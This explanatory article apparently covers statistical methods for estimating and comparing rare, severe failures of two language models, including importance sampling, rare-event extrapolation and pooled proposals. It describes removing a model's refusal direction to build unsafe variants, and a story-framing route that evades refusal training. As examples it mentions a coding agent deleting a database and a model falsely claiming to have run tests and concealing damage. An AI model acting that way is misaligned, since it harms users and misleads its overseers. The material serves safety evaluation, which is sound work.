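# Comparing two AI models' tail risks with importance sampling and rare-event extrapolation

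## What does it mean to compare two models' rare failures?

In AI evaluation, tail risk is the probability that a model commits a rare and severe failure under a stated distribution of inputs and outputs. Such a failure might be giving usable instructions for making a poison gas, or issuing a destructive command while operating a computer. Developers train their models to avoid these outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this training as pushing undesirable responses toward the tails of the output distribution, where they are atypical but still possible. Heavy use can make even rare failures frequent. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message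 would occur about 2,500 times a day.

A developer who replaces one model with another wants to know whether the newer model fails less often. In the examples below, A is the older model and B is the newer one.

### Two sources of chance

A language model takes a text input, called a query or prompt, and builds its response token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Chance therefore enters through the query that happens to arrive, and again through the response that the software happens to draw for it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that one fixed query draws the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of query x, and D for the distribution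 of queries. The tail risk is then the average of p(x) over queries drawn from D:

P(failure) = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D.

Two models can have the same average elicitation probability but fail in very different ways. Suppose A has an elicitation probability of one in a million on every query, while B fails every time on one query in a million and never on the rest. Both have a tail risk of one in a million. But a person who finds B's bad query can reproduce the failure at will, while with A they would have to resend a query about a million times to see a failure.

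Some researchers deliberately remove one source of chance. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had their models always output the most probable token, so whether a failure occurred depended only on the input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead held each query fixed and drew thousands of responses to it. They tested five models whose parameters anyone can download on 313 harmful queries from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. When the models gave one response per query, always choosing the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. After 10,000 random draws per query, at least one harmful response had appeared for 74.0% of the queries with Llama and 63.9% with Qwen. Llama looked safer than Qwen at smaller numbers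 of draws, but the order reversed after about 1,000 draws per query.

### The reference distribution and the failure rule

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, describes the general problem in terms of a distribution of inputs, a model, and a yes-or-no property of the model's output. The failure probability depends on all three, so a comparison of two models has to use the same input distribution and the same property for both.

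The fixed distribution of inputs is called the reference distribution, and changing it can reverse the ranking even if neither model changes. Suppose that A fails four times in a million on coding questions and once in a million on medical ones, while B fails once in a million on coding questions and three times in a million on medical ones. If 80% of the questions concern coding and the rest are medical, A's tail risk is 3.4 in a million and B's is 1.4 in a million. If only 20% concern coding, A's is 1.6 in a million and B's is 2.6 in a million.

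Evaluators choose reference distributions for different purposes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts with the same fixed random procedure for every model. The resulting probabilities are comparable across models, but Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as estimates of how often users will meet the behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) stay closer to real use. They take conversations that ChatGPT users had with an older GPT-5 model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the newer model write the next reply. Automated graders with fixed instructions then label the replies. This distribution is also a choice, because usage shifts with new applications, world events and the seasons.

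A comparison also has to hold the output settings fixed, including the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, and the number of attempts that count as one trial. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published result in which one method of attacking a model succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. The higher figure used the best of 392 responses per request, while the lower one used a single response. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Their example compares attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to two models given unequal numbers of attempts.

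That leaves the rule for what counts as a failure. For anything more complicated than a banned word, evaluators usually hand the decision to another AI model acting as a judge, and the judge makes mistakes. If a model truly fails at rate r, the judge reports on average

(true positive rate) × r + (false positive rate) × (1 − r),

where the true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs of each. Because its mistakes fall differently on the two systems, the measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60.

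Under the same formula, the judge's errors distort the comparison much more when failures are rare. Suppose A fails once per million responses and B half as often, and the judge catches every real failure but also flags 10 harmless responses per million. It will flag about 11 responses per million from A and 10.5 from B, so B will look about 5% safer when it is actually twice as safe. If the judge flags 12 harmless responses per million from B instead of 10, B will look worse than A. Unless someone checks the flagged responses, a comparison at these rates mostly measures differences in false alarms.

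### The risk ratio

Once the reference distribution and the failure rule are fixed, we can compare the two models with one number, the risk ratio, which is the newer model's failure probability divided by the older model's. A ratio of 0.5 means the newer model fails half as often, and a ratio above 1 means it fails more often.

A ranking only has to place this ratio on the correct side of 1, which can be easier than getting either rate right, because errors that affect both models equally cancel. Suppose that a method finds a fraction a of A's true failure probability and a fraction b of B's. Then

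estimated ratio = true ratio × (b / a).

Suppose model A's true failure rate is 4 in a million and that of the newer model, B, is 1 in a million, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.25. A method that finds a fifth of each model's failures estimates rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in a million. Both estimates are five times too low, but their ratio is still 0.25. A method that finds a tenth of A's failures and four fifths of B's estimates 0.4 and 0.8 in a million, a ratio of 2. The evaluator would then conclude that B fails twice as often as A, when it actually fails a quarter as often. The ranking is correct here as long as the fraction of B's failures found is less than four times the fraction of A's. When the true rates are closer together, a smaller difference between these fractions can reverse the ranking.

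Williams and colleagues separately scored how well their simulation predicted the direction of changes in misbehaviour between releases and how well it predicted the rates. It predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one was 21 times too low. These behaviours were common enough to count, so the results apply to rarer failures only by analogy.

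### Why counting fails

If a failure is rare, running the model many times and counting failures will usually give a count of zero, which puts only a loose upper limit on the failure probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. An evaluator who has seen no failures can put an upper 95% bound of about 3/n on the probability. Drug-safety researchers use the same bound, known as the rule of three, for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of an event in a trial does not mean a drug is free of it.

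A million trials without a failure are thus compatible with a failure rate as high as three in a million. If neither model fails in a million trials, each may have any rate from zero up to that bound, and the data don't show which is lower. The risk ratio can't be computed either, because the calculation needs at least one event in the comparison group (*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*). Wu and Hilton give a more extreme example, in which the sample average is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

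How many trials would settle the matter? *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives a standard approximation for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂ whose mean is p̄. A common convention is a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are equal, and that detects the stated difference 80% of the time (its power). The number of trials per model is then

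n = [1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose A fails once in a million trials and B half as often, so that p₁ = 10⁻⁶, p₂ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and p̄ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. The factors 1 − p are so close to 1 that they can be ignored, and both square roots become √(1.5 × 10⁻⁶). The numerator is (1.960 + 0.842)² × 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The squared sum is about 7.85, and *The experimental design of postmortem studies* lists the same value for this error rate and power. The denominator is (5 × 10⁻⁷)², or 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing gives about 47 million trials for each model.

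Those trials would produce about 47 failures from A and 24 from B, and nearly all the information lies in those 71 responses. By the same calculation, comparing any rate p with half of p takes about 47/p trials per model. At a rate of one in 10,000, that is roughly 470,000 trials per model, and every tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many. A smaller test can be inconclusive or misleading. With one million trials per model at the rates above, the safer model shows fewer failures in only 47% of tests. The two models tie in 35%, and the safer model shows more failures in the remaining 18%.

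### Three indirect routes

Importance sampling draws responses from a proposal distribution, in which failures are common, and then scales each failure down according to how much less likely it is under the model being studied. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations, sample responses from it, and reweight them to estimate how often the original would produce the same harm. They report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method relies on the proposal distribution giving reasonable probability to every important way the model fails. When comparing models A and B, this must be true for both, because a proposal that misses one of B's ways of failing will usually make B look too safe.

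The second route fits a curve to the riskiest cases seen and extends it. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred or a thousand queries, fit a line (after a transformation) to the ten highest, and use it to predict the highest probability likely among tens of thousands. To compare two models this way, the evaluator assumes that the pattern among the highest observed values continues past the data in both models, and that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for warning about one model but coarse for comparing two, because forecasts that are each off by up to a factor of ten, in opposite directions, can distort the ratio by up to a factor of a hundred.

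An evaluator can also count a milder behaviour, the precursor, and use it to infer the rate of the severe one. For example, a coding model that claims often enough to count that it ran a test it never ran might, far more rarely, conceal serious damage. To turn the precursor count into a tail risk, the evaluator multiplies it by the precursor link, which is the probability of the severe failure given that the precursor has occurred. Ranking two models by their precursor counts alone works only if the link is the same in both and neither fails severely without the precursor. The method of Eshra and colleagues also uses milder levels of behaviour to reach severe ones, but it measures the probability of each step in the model under test instead of using a link from another model.

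### What the evaluator can see

An outside evaluator can often only send queries to a model and read its text responses. This access is enough to count failures, to count their precursors, and to use the staged method of Eshra and colleagues, who ran it on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An evaluator with access to output probabilities can also read how likely the model was to produce a given text, so some estimates take far less computation. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in a single pass through the model, whereas repeated sampling might take thousands of responses. That probability is a stand-in for what they want to measure, because a model can give harmful help in many other words, and they note that repeated sampling comes closer.

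An evaluator with access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) can inspect and alter its computation. Angell and colleagues need this access to build their unsafe versions of the model, though they suggest later methods might need only output probabilities and the ability to write the start of a response. Liu and colleagues read the model's internal representations partway through a response, without altering the model, and devote more of their samples to the beginnings that look likely to end in failure.

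An evaluator who has less access to one model than the other can only use methods on both that work with the more limited access. Suppose the evaluator holds the weights of the older model but can only query the newer one. If they use the best available method on each, the two estimates will rest on different assumptions, and there is little reason to expect their errors to cancel in the ratio of the estimates. A weaker method applied to both models may rank them more reliably, provided that its errors are similar for the two.

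## How does importance sampling estimate a rare failure in one model?

A model can produce millions of responses before it fails by chance. But once an evaluator has a failing response from any source, a single pass through the model gives the probability that the model would have written it. Importance sampling therefore draws responses from a proposal distribution that produces failures more often, then uses the computed probabilities to correct the failure count.

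### The estimator and its error

Take one model and one query. Write P(y) for the probability that the model gives response y, and Q(y) for the probability of the same response under the proposal distribution. Let F(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability p is the total probability of all failing responses:

p = Σ P(y) F(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × F(y).

The second sum only multiplies and divides by Q(y), but that turns it into an average over responses drawn from Q. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight w(y). So the evaluator draws N responses from Q and computes

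p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) F(yᵢ).

If Q gives some probability to every failing response the model could produce, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p. Averaging these estimates over queries drawn from the reference distribution gives an estimate of the tail risk.

A language model's probability for a response is a product over its tokens, so the weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the model opens its answer to a harmful query with "Sure" once in 10,000 responses, the proposal does so half the time, and the two assign the same probabilities to every later token. Each response that opens this way then has a weight of 0.0002. Over a long response, small differences between the two multiply. If the model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

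How far a single estimate tends to fall from p depends on two things, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula for the variance. Let r be the fraction of the proposal's responses that fail. Let Q* be the model's own distribution conditioned on failure, so that Q*(y) is P(y)/p for failing responses and zero for the rest, and let Q_F be the proposal conditioned on failure in the same way. Then

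Var(p̂) = (p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² is the average of (Q*(y)/Q_F(y) − 1)² over the proposal's failures. The first term is large when the proposal seldom fails. The second is large when the proposal fails in different proportions from the model, for example by producing one kind of failure constantly and another, which the model commits just as often, hardly ever.

Both terms are zero if the proposal is Q* itself. Every sample is then a failure with weight exactly p, so one sample is enough to find p. The evaluator can't write down Q* directly, because its formula contains p, but can still aim for a model close to it, one that always fails and whose failures have the same relative frequencies as the original model's.

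A proposal can fall well short of this ideal and still need far fewer samples than direct sampling. Suppose p is one in a million, half the proposal's responses fail, and all the failures have equal weights. Then r is 0.5, χ² is zero, and each failure has a weight of p/r, or two in a million. In 100 samples the evaluator expects 50 failures, which give an estimate of 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million. The number of failures has a standard deviation of 5, so the relative standard error is 10%. Direct sampling has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np), so it needs 100 million responses to reach 10%.

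### When the proposal misses a way of failing

The equal weights in that example are hard to achieve. Under-coverage occurs when the proposal gives some group of failures far less probability than the model does. Those failures then have very large weights but almost never appear in the sample.

Suppose a coding agent can destroy a customer's database in two ways. It issues a delete command in 0.4 of every million tasks and runs a faulty migration script in 0.6 of every million, so its true failure rate is one in a million. The evaluator builds a proposal from examples of the delete command. The proposal produces the delete command in half of its responses and the faulty script in one response per 100,000. Responses that fail in the same way have equal weights.

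With 1,000 samples, the evaluator has a 99% chance of never seeing the faulty script. In that case, they will see about 500 delete commands, each with a weight of 0.8 in a million, and estimate a rate of 0.4 in a million. In the remaining 1% of runs, the script appears, usually once, with a weight of 0.06, which raises the estimate to about 60 in a million. The estimator is still unbiased because the rare, huge overestimates exactly balance the usual underestimates on average, but an evaluator normally runs it only once and will probably get an underestimate.

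The usual diagnostics don't help, because the evaluator computes them from the same samples. One is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. For 100 equal weights it is 100. If one of those weights is 100 times larger than the others, it drops to about 4, which shows that a single response dominates the estimate. But in the database example, the 500 sampled failures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 500, which doesn't indicate a problem.

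| | What the evaluator computes in 99% of runs | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Relative standard error with 1,000 samples | 3% | 600% |
| Effective sample size as a share of failures drawn | 100% | 0.006% |

The evaluator would report a narrow 95% interval, roughly 0.375 to 0.425 in a million, that excludes the true value. So although a low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, a high one shows only that the failures already found have similar weights. Yang and colleagues say the same of their own method, since failures that no sample contains can make χ² arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

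### How many samples are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, relate the number of samples to the distance between the proposal and the distribution it stands in for. Applied to a failure probability, their result is that the evaluator needs roughly

N ≈ exp[D(Q*‖Q)]

samples, where D(Q*‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal to the one used. This is the average of ln(Q*(y)/Q(y)) over responses drawn from Q*, that is, over the model's own failures. With many more samples than this the estimate is accurate, and with many fewer it is usually far too low.

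Direct sampling, where the proposal is the model itself, provides a check on the formula. Q*(y)/Q(y) is then 1/p for every failure, so the divergence is ln(1/p) and the formula gives 1/p samples. For a failure with probability one in a million, that is a million responses, the expected number needed to see it once. A useful proposal has to bring the divergence well below ln(1/p), which is 13.8 here.

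Long responses are difficult because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the divergence, and the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.05 per token over 200 tokens adds up to 10 and requires about 22,000 samples. An average of 0.1 over the same length adds up to 20 and requires about 485 million, more than direct sampling would need for a one-in-a-million failure.

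The rule requires ln(Q*(y)/Q(y)) to be close to its average for most of the model's failures. The database example doesn't meet this condition because the log ratio is about −0.2 for the delete command and 11 for the faulty script. The divergence is about 6.5, so the rule gives a sample size of 670, but the evaluator would need 100,000 samples to expect to see the script once. In practice, no one can compute the divergence without already having samples of the model's failures. The result is more useful for explaining why a proposal needs many samples than for showing that a sample is large enough.

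### Searching over inputs

In 2024, Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to look for rare inputs instead of rare responses, since their models always chose the most probable next token. They tested transformers of one, two and four layers, far smaller than any deployed model, on eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or shuffled pieces of Python code. They counted it as a failure when the model chose a particular target token. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method about 65,000 calls to the model.

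One way to build a proposal distribution is to measure how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score on average, then make the helpful tokens more likely, treating every position separately. Another is to take a random walk through the space of inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the score. The random walk can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

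Both importance sampling methods beat direct sampling, but neither was precise. Wu and Hilton's loss is zero for a perfect estimate. On the four-layer model, guessing the same well-chosen constant for every target had an average loss of 2.62, the position-by-position method 1.92, and the random walk 1.48. An estimate that is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high has a loss of about 1.48. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a correction curve fitted to the known probabilities of other targets. An evaluator who doesn't know any of the true probabilities can't do this.

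A method's accuracy also varied between models. On prompts that paired letters with words beginning with them, the position-by-position method had a loss of 0.80 for the one-layer model and 2.30 for the four-layer model, compared with 2.50 for a constant guess. The method was fairly informative for the smaller model but nearly useless for the larger one on the same inputs, even though it built a new proposal for each model. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which this method ignores.

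They also describe a case in which any search would fail. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards to the input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling needs actual examples of the failure, so an evaluator who can't find any will estimate a probability of zero.

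### Steering a model's activations

Angell and colleagues applied the method to outputs instead of inputs, and to much larger models. Their proposal is an unsafe variant of the model under test. To make it, they run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, average its internal activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the activations associated with refusing. Removing part of the activations' component along this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often, and they can adjust how much they remove.

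Strong steering produces many harmful responses, but they may be unlike those the original model would generate, which makes the weights uneven. Angell and colleagues use two methods to keep sampling closer to the original model. The first draws each token from a blend of the original's and the variant's probabilities. If the original's share of the blend is 20%, no single token can have a ratio above 5, though 200 such ratios can still multiply into a huge weight. The second uses the variant to generate the first few tokens and the original to generate the rest. The later tokens then have ratios of exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. This should work well when the opening determines whether the model refuses, and less well for a failure that develops late in a response.

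The remaining settings are the strength of steering, the share of the original model in the mix, and the point at which to switch. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, an established technique for rare events. They generate responses under many random settings and keep the harmful ones. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the random settings that produced it, then select the settings that give these responses the highest weighted average log probability. This amounts to minimizing D(Q*‖Q), the divergence that governs the sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result. They choose the settings using 10% of the queries, then use the same settings for all of a model's queries. The procedure can only account for failures that appeared under one of the trial settings, so it won't reveal a way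 of failing that steering misses at every strength.

The five models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For most of the 313 harmful queries, 1,000 weighted samples gave an estimate close to the rate from 10,000 direct samples. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that 500 weighted samples were enough in that range. They found similar reductions for flattery and for invented facts in response to harmless questions, and the advantage over direct sampling was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

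The direct samples that served as the reference are unreliable at low rates. If a query's true rate is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 samples contains one harmful response on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues left out the queries with none, so the remaining reference values for queries at this rate are on average 58% too high. The experiment is therefore good evidence at rates of one in a thousand and above, and much rougher evidence at one in 10,000.

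Below that, the experiment doesn't check the estimates. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion. This may be correct, but the estimate could also be this low because the steered variant rarely produced the harmful answers that Phi-4 is most likely to give. When another model reworded the question, the estimate rose to 1.5 in a thousand. Direct sampling does support the high estimates. In a test of 100 queries, each sampled 100 times, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of the original queries, and to 61% when each was replaced by the rewording with the highest estimate.

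All these tests used single questions and models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. Angell and colleagues suggest adding a simulated user for conversations of several turns, but they did not test this.

### Changing a model's weights

To find a steering direction and choose the settings, Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour and some actual failures. These are very hard to get when the failure rate is one in a billion. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published Iterative Unalignment, a method that needs no examples of the failure and trains the model's weights to make it common.

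Training requires a score, called the surrogate, that the evaluator can compute for any response and that rises as the failure becomes more likely. If the failure is that a certain word appears, the surrogate can be the word's log probability averaged over the steps, which gives a useful signal even when the word never appears. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, a suggested surrogate is the probability of the delete command, since the failure can't happen without that command.

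In each round, the method draws 128 responses from the current proposal and adjusts the proposal's weights to raise the surrogate minus a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from the original model's. It then increases the penalty's strength if the effective sample size is below a target, which means the importance weights are too uneven, and decreases it otherwise. After 300 rounds, the evaluator freezes the proposal and draws fresh samples for the estimate.

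Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 rare events in two small models, GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In most of the events, one particular token appeared in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are useful for testing because their true probabilities can be found without waiting for them to happen, though they are not safety failures. At every step of an ordinary response, the model assigns the target token some probability. Adding these probabilities over the steps before the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all, so even responses without the token contribute information. With about a million responses, they measured a probability of 1.08 in a billion to within a relative standard error of 1.3%. Counting occurrences would take about 100 billion responses to reach even 10%.

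Yang and colleagues used these references to compare their method with direct sampling on 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small. For tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, their method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. They put the running time at about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, including training the proposal, compared with about 25 days for direct sampling. For tokens in this range, their method reduced computation by a factor of more than 800 at every level of accuracy and every response length that they plotted for GPT-2 Small.

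The savings shrank for harder events. When three given words all had to appear in any order, the proposal had to cover every ordering, and the largest saving fell to 196-fold in samples and 11-fold in computation. For multi-word events with probabilities of about one in 10,000 or higher, direct sampling took less computation, because training the proposal used more than it saved. For single tokens of similar rarity in 10-token responses, the larger model, Gemma-2, needed about 1,450 samples, compared with 350 for GPT-2 Small.

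Yang and colleagues also describe two ways the method fails. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal concentrates on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates are far too low, as in the database example. The same happens if the surrogate leaves out some of the ways the event can happen, and the penalty can't restore them. In a preliminary test, they trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and then used it to estimate the chance that either "connect" or some other word appeared. The error grew as they added more alternative words.

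Mean squared relative error, a standard measure of accuracy, can make poor estimates look good. For a token with a probability near one in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure the method improved on direct sampling more for this token than for any other event. An estimate that is too low is off by at most 100% of the true value, however many orders of magnitude it misses by, whereas one that is 100 times too high is off by 9,900%. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude, so that being ten times too low counts the same as being ten times too high.

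In the single-token tests, the surrogate was the log probability of the token that defined the event, which is about as well matched as a surrogate can be. For real failures such as deception or sabotage, an evaluator would have to invent a surrogate and could not check the resulting estimates against a known probability. It is unknown how accurate those estimates would be.

Even with a good surrogate, the estimates are only modestly accurate for comparing two models. For GPT-2 Small events rarer than one in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error with 128 samples per estimate averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. More samples reduce this error, but the plots that average over events stop at half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three, because Yang and colleagues could not practically validate tighter targets. That is still larger than the factor of two between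 a model and a successor that fails half as often.

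## Can the same proposal distribution be used for both models?

An evaluator who has built a good proposal for the older model, A, will want to reuse it for the newer one, B. This saves the work of building a second proposal and the time needed to generate a second set of responses, since generating a response token by token takes much longer than scoring a finished one. The evaluator could draw one set of N responses from the proposal Q, compute the probability of each response under both models, and weight each response by P_A(y)/Q(y) for A and P_B(y)/Q(y) for B.

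Both estimates are unbiased if Q gives some probability to every failing response that either model could produce. This condition is easy to meet because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. But it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates from a practical number of samples. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. A shared proposal can make the risk fairly easy to estimate for A while giving an estimate with very high variance for B.

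### A proposal built for the older model

Suppose a developer has trained A not to explain how to make a certain poison. A still does so in 10 of every million responses, always by answering outright (route 1). Further training produces B, which answers outright in only 1 of every million responses. But B also fails in a way that A never does. In 50 of every million responses, it tells a short story in which a character recites the recipe (route 2). B's total failure rate is therefore 51 in a million, and the risk ratio of B to A is 5.1.

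The evaluator builds a proposal from A's failures. Half of the responses drawn from it answer outright, and one in 100,000 tells the story. For simplicity, assume that all failures by the same route have equal weights. An outright answer then has a weight of 20 millionths for A and 2 millionths for B. A story has a weight of zero for A and 5 for B.

With 1,000 samples, the evaluator has a 99% chance of seeing no stories. In that case, they will see about 500 outright answers and estimate failure rates of 10 in a million for A and 1 in a million for B, each with a reported relative standard error of about 3%. They will conclude that B is ten times safer than A, although B actually fails five times as often. In the other 1% of runs, a story appears, usually once, and its weight raises B's estimate to about 5,000 in a million, roughly 100 times too high.

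The sample-size rule, exp[D(Q\*‖Q)], gives very different sample sizes for the two models. All of A's failures are outright answers, as are half of the proposal's responses. The divergence is ln 2, so the rule gives 2 samples. Stories make up 98% of B's failures but only about 0.001% of the proposal's responses. The divergence is 11.2, so the rule gives about 73,000 samples.

To reach a relative standard error of 10%, the evaluator would need 100 samples for A and about 9.6 million for B. Sampling directly from B would take only about 2 million, because the proposal produces stories one-fifth as often as B does.

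A shared proposal can also work badly when B has no new way of failing. Angell and colleagues sample the opening of a response from an unsafe variant and the rest from the original model. If the original model is A, the later tokens cancel out of A's weight, which makes the proposal efficient for A. But each of those tokens contributes a ratio of P_B to P_A to B's weight, and these ratios multiply over the rest of the response.

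### A separate proposal for each model

The evaluator can fix this by building a second proposal for B. Suppose half of its responses tell the story and one in a hundred answers outright. If the evaluator draws 500 responses from each proposal and uses each set only for its own model, both estimated rates have a relative standard error of about 4.5%. The estimated ratio is centred on 5.1, with a relative standard error of about 6%.

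That result holds only if the search for B's proposal finds the stories. Angell et al. and Yang et al. both build a new proposal for each model, but the search still starts from the evaluator's idea of what a failure looks like. If the evaluator trains B's proposal to raise the probability that a response opens with "Sure", the proposal will learn to answer outright, and the stories may stay as rare as they were under the old one.

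Yang and colleagues consider it essential that the surrogate, the score that guides this training, is high for every important kind of failure. A surrogate that is also high for some harmless responses mainly wastes samples. When comparing two models, it is therefore better to use a score broad enough to include failures that only one of them might show. In the poison example, the probability of naming a key ingredient would be a better surrogate than the probability of opening with "Sure", because the recipe needs that ingredient whether or not a character recites it.

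The same procedure can give a more accurate estimate for one model than for the other. Yang and colleagues' method needed about four times as many samples for Gemma-2 as for GPT-2 Small, and they suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be part of the reason. An evaluator who gives both models the same number of samples may therefore get a good estimate for one and a poor estimate for the other.

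A failure found in only one search will also look as though it belongs to only one model. Suppose A also told the story, in 100 of every million responses, but the search on A missed it. A's true failure rate would be 110 in a million, so B, at 51, would be less than half as risky. With separate proposals, the evaluator would still usually estimate 10 in a million for A and 51 for B, and would wrongly report the story as a dangerous new behaviour in B when A already had it.

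### Pooling the samples

The evaluator can avoid this by scoring every response under both models, whichever proposal produced it. The method comes from computer graphics, where Veach and Guibas (1995), in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, combined samples from several distributions, each suited to a different part of the problem. Their rule for weighting the samples is the balance heuristic. If a share α_A of the responses comes from A's proposal and a share α_B from B's, the weight of a response y for model m is

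w_m(y) = P_m(y) / [α_A Q_A(y) + α_B Q_B(y)].

The denominator is the probability of the response under the whole mixture, so the weight doesn't depend on which proposal produced it.

With 500 responses from each proposal, 25.5% of the mixture's responses are outright answers and 25% are stories. An outright answer has a weight of about 39 in a million for A and 3.9 in a million for B, and a story has a weight of 200 in a million for B. The estimates centre on the true values, 10 in a million for A and 51 in a million for B. In the version where A also tells stories, B's proposal in effect finds the failures that the search on A missed. Each story then has a weight of 400 in a million for A, so the estimate for A is about 110 in a million.

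Including both proposals in the denominator makes the estimate for B more reliable. An evaluator could instead divide each response's probability by its probability under the proposal it came from, then average the results. This is also unbiased, but the 500 responses from A's proposal would almost always contain no stories and give an estimate of 1 in a million for B, while the 500 from B's proposal would give 51 in a million. The average would be 26 in a million, about half the true rate, in more than 99% of runs. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) describes the general trade-off, in which weighting by the mixture requires more probability calculations but gives a lower variance.

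He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, review what the balance heuristic guarantees. For two proposals with equal shares, the variance of the pooled estimate for either model is at most

2σ²/N + p²/N,

where σ²/N is the variance that the better proposal for that model would have achieved with all N samples. The better proposal can be a different one for each model, and the evaluator doesn't have to know which it is. Pooling may therefore cost each model somewhat more than half of its effective sample, which is a small price if the other proposal would have been wrong by orders of magnitude.

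Taking an equal share of the samples from each proposal becomes wasteful when there are many proposals. In a test by He and Owen, the event had a probability of about 67 in a million and was spread over eight separate regions of a three-dimensional space. They used 108 proposals plus the original distribution. Equal shares reduced the variance 65-fold compared with direct sampling. Using a first batch of 10,000 samples to choose better shares reduced it 1,664-fold. The improved mixture took 84% of its samples from two proposals aimed at the region that held 94% of the event's probability.

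Choosing shares this way for only one model can harm a comparison. With shares optimized for A, almost all samples would come from the proposal that answers outright and few from the one that tells stories. For estimating several quantities from the same sample, He and Owen discuss choosing shares that minimize the largest variance or a weighted sum of the variances. They also set a minimum share for every proposal, a tenth of an equal share in their experiments, and prove that such minimums increase the variance only slightly.

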